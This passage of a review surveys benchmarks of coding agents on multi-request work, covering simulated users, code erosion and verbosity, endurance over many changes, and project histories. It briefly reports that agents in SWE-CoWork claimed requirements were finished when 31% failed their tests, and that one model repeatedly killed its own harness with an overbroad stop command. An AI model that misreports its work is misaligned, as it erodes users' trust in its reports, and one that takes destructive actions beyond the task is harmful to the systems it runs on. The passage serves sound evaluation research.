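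These edits lowered the average success rate of nine models by 7.7 points. Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 85.2% to 83.3%, and GPT-5.5 from 80.5% to 79.2%. MiniMax M2.7 fell from 76.5% to 62.7%, and from third place to eighth. In 63% of the failed runs, the user's conflicting code was still there at the end.

Tan and colleagues call this a controlled extreme, and it doesn't show how agents handle typical edits, many of which are presumably improvements. Keeping the user's code also may not always be a mistake. If a user puts the same lines back three times, a human colleague might reasonably conclude that the user wants them there. The best response would often be to explain the conflict and ask, but the tests score only the final code.

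### Requirements spread over a company

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) replaces the single user with a simulated company of 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what the agent needs. The benchmark, from November 2026, has 101 assignments, each in a different real project. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* that an assignment starts with a note of about 200 words, and that six colleagues on average hold the important requirements. The agent can also search documents, old chats and a project board, some of which contradict one another.

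Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed only seven and eight of the 101 assignments, respectively. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions on a topic to the colleague responsible for it, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because agents didn't follow up when a colleague put off answering. Of the requirements that agents reported as finished, 31% failed their tests.

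In SWE-CoWork, GPT-6 Astra passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests when it received all the requirements at the start, but it completed no more assignments. In AppWorld-UL, by contrast, GPT-5.5 did far better once it had all the user's answers. This is probably because the assignments in SWE-CoWork are much larger, so even an agent that has all the requirements nearly always gets something wrong.

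### Whether simulated users resemble real ones

The main objection to all these benchmarks is that a language model playing the user may not behave like a real one. *UserSWE* cites Seshadri and colleagues, who concluded in 2026 that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people in tests of agents. It also cites other work in which the choice of persona substantially changed the scores.

In UserSWE, four agents repeated the 50 single-issue tasks with a user who always described the symptom clearly and suspected the right cause. Only 19% of the recorded sessions open this way. With this ideal user, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 0.580 to 0.656 and Claude Opus 5's from 0.668 to 0.688, while Kimi K3's fell from 0.470 to 0.428. The ranking of the four agents stayed the same. Some of these changes may be chance because there were so few tasks, but they suggest that the choice of user affects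 the scores more than the ranking.

The safeguards in both benchmarks mostly ensure that every agent gets a comparable user. FeatureLoop ties each complaint to a failed test. UserSWE fixes the facts and personas in advance, and reviewers spent 50 hours checking the user's messages before release. Limiting what a simulated user can say seems to help, as it did with the phone customers in τ²-bench, but a consistent user can still behave differently from a real one.

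Wu and colleagues tested realism more directly. Four people read pairs of conversations, one with the original user and one with the simulated user, and tried to identify the real one. They chose the simulated user 46% of the time, which is not reliably different from guessing. This shows that the messages look natural, but the test did not measure whether they have the same effect on an agent. By Wu and colleagues' measure, the simulated user conveyed only about 73% of what the original user had asked for.

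In FeatureLoop, the user is also unusually attentive. A complaint can come as soon as the agent stops working, and it describes a fault that the tests have confirmed. A real user who checks the monthly invoice totals only once a month might not notice an error for weeks, and by then the agent could have built several features on those totals. But a real user could also explain a fault in more detail and insist on more than two corrections. The 64.1% could therefore be too high or too low for real work.

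A more convincing check would have developers and a simulated user work through the same tasks with the same agents, then compare the agents' scores. FeatureLoop, UserSWE and SWE-Together don't report such a comparison. Until someone does, the results that depend least on the simulation are probably the most reliable, such as the finding that agents later broke 11.4% of working requirements.

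## SlopCodeBench and StaminaBench: code quality and endurance over many changes

FeatureLoop and BOBA-Bench evaluate an agent's code only by running it. SlopCodeBench also measures how the structure of the code changes from request to request. StaminaBench keeps sending requests until the agent fails. SWE-CI and SWE-STEPS take their changes from the histories of real projects.

### A search tool in five requests

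*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 problems, each with three to eight requests, for a total of 196. The agent starts each problem with an empty folder. The requests describe only what a user of the program would see, such as its commands and output, so the agent decides the whole design of the code. Each request opens a new conversation in a new container, and only the project folder carries over. The agent never sees the tests or their results.

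In one problem, the agent writes a command-line tool that searches source code:

1. Search Python files for an exact text or a regular expression (a pattern of characters).
2. Search JavaScript and C++ files too.
3. Search by the structure of the code. For example, the pattern `print($X)` should find every call to `print` with a single argument and report what `$X` stood for.
4. Select particular kinds of code element, and fix matches automatically.
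5. Support Go, Rust and Java.

For the first request, the tool can treat every file as plain text, and a loop that looks for names ending in `.py` is enough. The second request needs only a few more file endings. The third requires the tool to parse each language, because brackets can contain other brackets, as in `print(f(a, b))`. If an agent has kept everything about a language in one place, it can add a parser there, and the fifth request takes three more entries. An agent that has scattered checks for each language through the program has to find and extend every one, though both designs can pass all the tests for the first request.

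Orlanski and colleagues print part of a solution to this problem as it stood after the fifth request. Most of its decisions are in one 117-line function, which handles every kind of rule and every source of matches in a single loop.

### Erosion and verbosity

SlopCodeBench's first quality measure, structural erosion, is based on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. A function without any branches has a complexity of 1, and each simple `if` adds 1. Every function gets a weight, which the paper calls its mass:

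mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = (mass of functions with complexity above 10) / (mass of all functions).

Suppose a program has four functions, each with a complexity of 5 and 16 lines, and a fifth with a complexity of 12 and 100 lines. The four small functions have a mass of 20 each and the large one has a mass of 120, so erosion is 120/200, or 0.60. If the agent splits the large function into two, with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion falls to 0, although the program does the same thing and has the same number of branches.

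The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code) / (all lines).

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules to detect wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that is both wasteful and duplicated counts once.

The table shows six of the 15 models tested. For each model, it gives the share of requests for which all tests passed, the new tests passed, and at least the core tests passed. Core tests cover behaviour that the request explicitly mentions or shows.

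| Model | All tests (%) | New tests (%) | Core tests (%) | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8 | 28.1 | 66.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7 | 23.5 | 62.8 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7 | 18.9 | 51.0 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7 | 20.9 | 67.3 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2 | 20.9 | 65.8 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 28.1 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

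No agent solved a whole problem. The tests include some rare cases that the requests don't state and agents have to infer. The large gap between results on core tests and on all new tests suggests that these cases caused many of the failures.

Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one eight-request problem, Claude Opus 4.7 began with a 38-line main function that used a standard library to read the command-line options. By the end, the function had 240 lines and read the options itself. Seven options each had two nearly identical branches, one for each way of writing the option (such as `--role admin` and `--role=admin`), and the agent never moved the repeated code into a helper. In *agent copy pasta*, a blog post about an earlier version of the benchmark with 20 problems, Orlanski calls agents "exceptionally lazy" about such extensions.

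The average cost of a request also grew 2.2-fold from the first request to the last. Bad design may have contributed, but a longer program also takes more reading, however tidy it is. SlopCodeBench can't separate the two causes because it has no runs in which an agent gets a well-designed program halfway through a problem.

### Comparison with human projects

Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects the same way, using up to 30 commits from each. The latest versions averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' programs. The human averages barely depended on a project's popularity. Erosion averaged 0.33 in projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars and 0.37 in those with more than 10,000.

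This is good evidence that agents structure code unusually, but people did not attempt the same problems. Many of the human projects are libraries or frameworks, and a small command-line tool may naturally have more of its logic in one place.

The paper also reports that erosion grows five times as fast per step in agents' code as in human code. That comparison is weaker because the steps differ. An agent's step adds a whole new feature to a small program, while a step in the human projects is the gap between two randomly chosen commits, usually in a much larger codebase where any one change affects the average less.

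### Asking for cleaner code

Orlanski and colleagues also tried prompting agents to avoid oversized functions, heavy nesting and other bad habits. This lowered GPT-5.5's erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. Both measures started lower but mostly still rose from request to request. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code ended up cleaner than it began.

GPT-5.5 also passed all tests on fewer requests with this prompt (9.2% instead of 14.8%). GPT-5.4 dropped by 1.5 points and GPT-5.3 Codex stayed the same, so the loss may be partly due to chance. A second prompt, which asked the agent to plan first, had similar effects. On average, the two prompts made each request 12.1% more expensive.

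The habit may come from training. Kadam cites one study in which reward models scored longer answers higher, and another in which a common training method made answers longer, especially wrong ones. Neither study covered code quality, so this explanation remains a guess.

### StaminaBench: up to 100 changes to one server

In StaminaBench, the agent writes a small web server that stores records and then gets up to 100 requests to change it. One server stores a coffee roaster's batches and customer subscriptions. One early request is to add a grind preference to subscriptions, rename the field for a batch's weight, allow longer country names, record the last shipment date and report the number of batches.

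A language model usually picks such changes from a fixed menu. An ordinary program then checks that they are valid and generates the tests from the updated specification, so the series can be as long as the testers' budget allows. The tests are cumulative and contact the server only over the network. The agent keeps its files and its conversation, but the harness shortens the conversation when it gets too long.

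The score is the number of requests that pass before the first failure, averaged over 20 servers. It includes the opening request, so the maximum is 101. In some runs, the agent gets two more attempts after a failure, with either a bare message that something is wrong or a detailed report. These are the results for two models in the OpenCode harness:

| Model | No retries | Two retries, bare message | Two retries, detailed report |
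|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 4.5 | 10.7 | 57.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 1.1 | 2.8 | 39.4 |

The detailed report matters much more than the extra attempts. It is also far more precise than most users' complaints. For instance, it can show that the server accepted a coffee batch with an empty roast level instead of returning an error, and include the exact reply.

A score of 4.5 out of 101 sounds like a collapse, but it doesn't take a very unreliable agent to produce it. If every request passes with probability p, the expected number of passes before the first failure is

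p / (1 − p),

ignoring the upper limit. An average of 4.5 corresponds to a success rate of about 82% per request, and since a request combines about five changes, to roughly 96% per change. An average of 57 corresponds to about 99% per request, allowing for the limit. StaminaBench therefore separates reliable agents well, but it makes the differences between them look larger than they are on any single request.

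Sobal and colleagues suggest that agents pay less attention to their instructions as the conversation grows. The most common mistakes break rules in an instruction file that stays in the project folder throughout, such as rules about when a field may be empty. Declining attention can't explain every failure, because four of the seven models averaged less than one passed request in OpenCode without retries. They often failed the first request, when the conversation was still short.

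The harness made a large difference. With detailed reports, GLM-5 passed 57.0 requests in OpenCode but only 15.1 in Mini-SWE, a simpler harness. Without retries, it had done slightly better in Mini-SWE (6.2 compared with 4.5). Some runs ended for reasons unrelated to the server's code. When agents had up to ten retries, 13 of GLM-5's 20 runs ended because the OpenHands harness wrongly stayed in an error state after detecting a loop. In 11 of 20 runs, Nemotron Super tried to stop its server with a command so broad that it also shut down OpenHands.

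All seven models have open weights. Sobal and colleagues left out closed models because of the cost, which they estimate at about $13,600 for one set of 20 servers with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### SWE-CI: months of history

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 pairs of versions from 68 real Python projects. The two versions in a pair are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. Two agents, normally running on the same model, start from the older version and have up to 20 rounds to make the newer version's tests pass. In each round, the first agent examines the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and the second implements them. The next requirements therefore depend on what the code can do so far, whereas most multi-request benchmarks fix their requests in advance.

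Let n be the number of tests that currently pass, n₀ the number that passed at the start and n* the number that pass in the newer version. Progress after a round is

a = (n − n₀) / (n* − n₀), if n is at least n₀

a = (n − n₀) / n₀, otherwise.

The main score, EvoScore, is a weighted average over the rounds,

EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ,

where i is the number of the round. With γ above 1, later rounds count more, which is meant to reward code that stays easy to change.

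The score doesn't isolate that quality very well. An agent that is good at each round's requirements also scores highly, and the later requirements tend to be the hard ones left over from earlier rounds. The penalty for breaking tests is also small. If 100 tests pass at the start and 120 pass in the newer version, gaining ten tests adds 0.5, but ending ten below the start subtracts only 0.1.

Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so for more than half.

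### SWE-STEPS: the same changes alone and in sequence

SWE-STEPS contains 168 chains of 3 to 11 pull requests from six Python projects. In *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, by Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues (2026), agents made the same changes either one at a time, starting each from the developers' code, or in sequence, building on their own code in one conversation. They saw the test results and had three rounds of work per change. On a subset of 80 changes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 66% one at a time and 44% in sequence, while GPT-5.2 Chat fell less, from 56% to 49%.

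Shastry and colleagues attribute the drop to faults and poor code left over from earlier changes. But in 20 of the 45 Claude Sonnet 4.5 failures they analyzed, the agent worked on an earlier request instead of the current one, which suggests another cause. In one case it was supposed to fix a function in the data library pandas, saw old test output about a different feature, and started implementing that feature again.

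With another harness, Aider, agents did considerably better when each change started a new conversation and only the files carried over. But in BOBA-Bench, one continuous conversation helped. The models there are newer and probably cope better with long conversations, which may explain the difference, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Shastry and colleagues also tracked cognitive complexity, which measures how hard code is to follow, and technical debt, an estimate of the work needed to clean it up. In three projects, agents' code generally accumulated more of both than the developers' code. In the other three, the pattern was erratic, partly because agents often failed to make the changes.

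### Whether messy code fails later

Tracking these measures helps an agent only if they reveal something the current tests miss, and the evidence that they predict failure is weak. Orlanski and colleagues found almost no correlation between erosion after one request and the pass rate on the next (−0.02). The number of lines in the program had a stronger correlation with the pass rate (−0.21). Erosion had a small correlation with the cost of the next request (0.17), but the number of lines predicted it much better (0.50).

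Correlations like these can hide a real effect, for example if capable agents tend to write complex code and also cope well with it. An experiment that changes the quality of the code is more informative. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) reports one, run in November 2026 on 35 SlopCodeBench problems with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (released in September), GLM-5.3 Flash (released in August), Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. After every step that changed code, the agent received a list of changed functions with a complexity above 6 and changed lines that its own tests had not run. A control group received the same instructions without the measurements.

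In the control group, erosion averaged 0.43 for DeepSeek, 0.53 for GLM and 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna, so newer models still write eroded code. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the repeated instructions alone lowered erosion to 0.05. With the measurements, erosion stayed close to zero for all four models through every request, which the prompts in the original study had not achieved.

The cleaner programs passed, on average, 1.7 percentage points fewer of the final hidden tests, a difference that could be chance. When Chapados and colleagues counted missing results as failures, the gap grew to 4 points and was statistically significant, perhaps because tidying used part of the agents' token budget.

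Some of the improvement in erosion was also superficial, as with the split function. For the three models other than Haiku, undoing the simplest splits in both groups removed more than 80% of the difference. But their programs also had 14–21% fewer branches in total, so the agents did simplify some of the code.

Chapados and colleagues still expect simpler code to help in larger projects and over longer series of requests. This is plausible because the SlopCodeBench programs are small enough for an agent to reread, and a chain of at most eight requests may be too short for the benefit to appear. Orlanski and colleagues also cite older research that links poor structure to higher maintenance costs in human projects.

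For now, though, passing thorough tests seems to matter more than structure. This fits BOBA-Bench's finding that agents' code is nearly as good to build on as human code once it has passed its tests. SWE-CI is also consistent with this. On tasks the agents solved, all 20 models tended to score worse than the human developers on a standard maintainability index, although 15 of them followed formatting and naming conventions better.

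A high verbosity score can also reflect a reasonable design choice. Hugging Face's Transformers library scores 0.45, about the same as the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. This duplicates a lot of code, but it lets developers change one model without affecting the others.

The case for measuring quality is stronger when people have to read the code. In METR's study, for example, maintainers rejected some working patches only because the code quality was poor.
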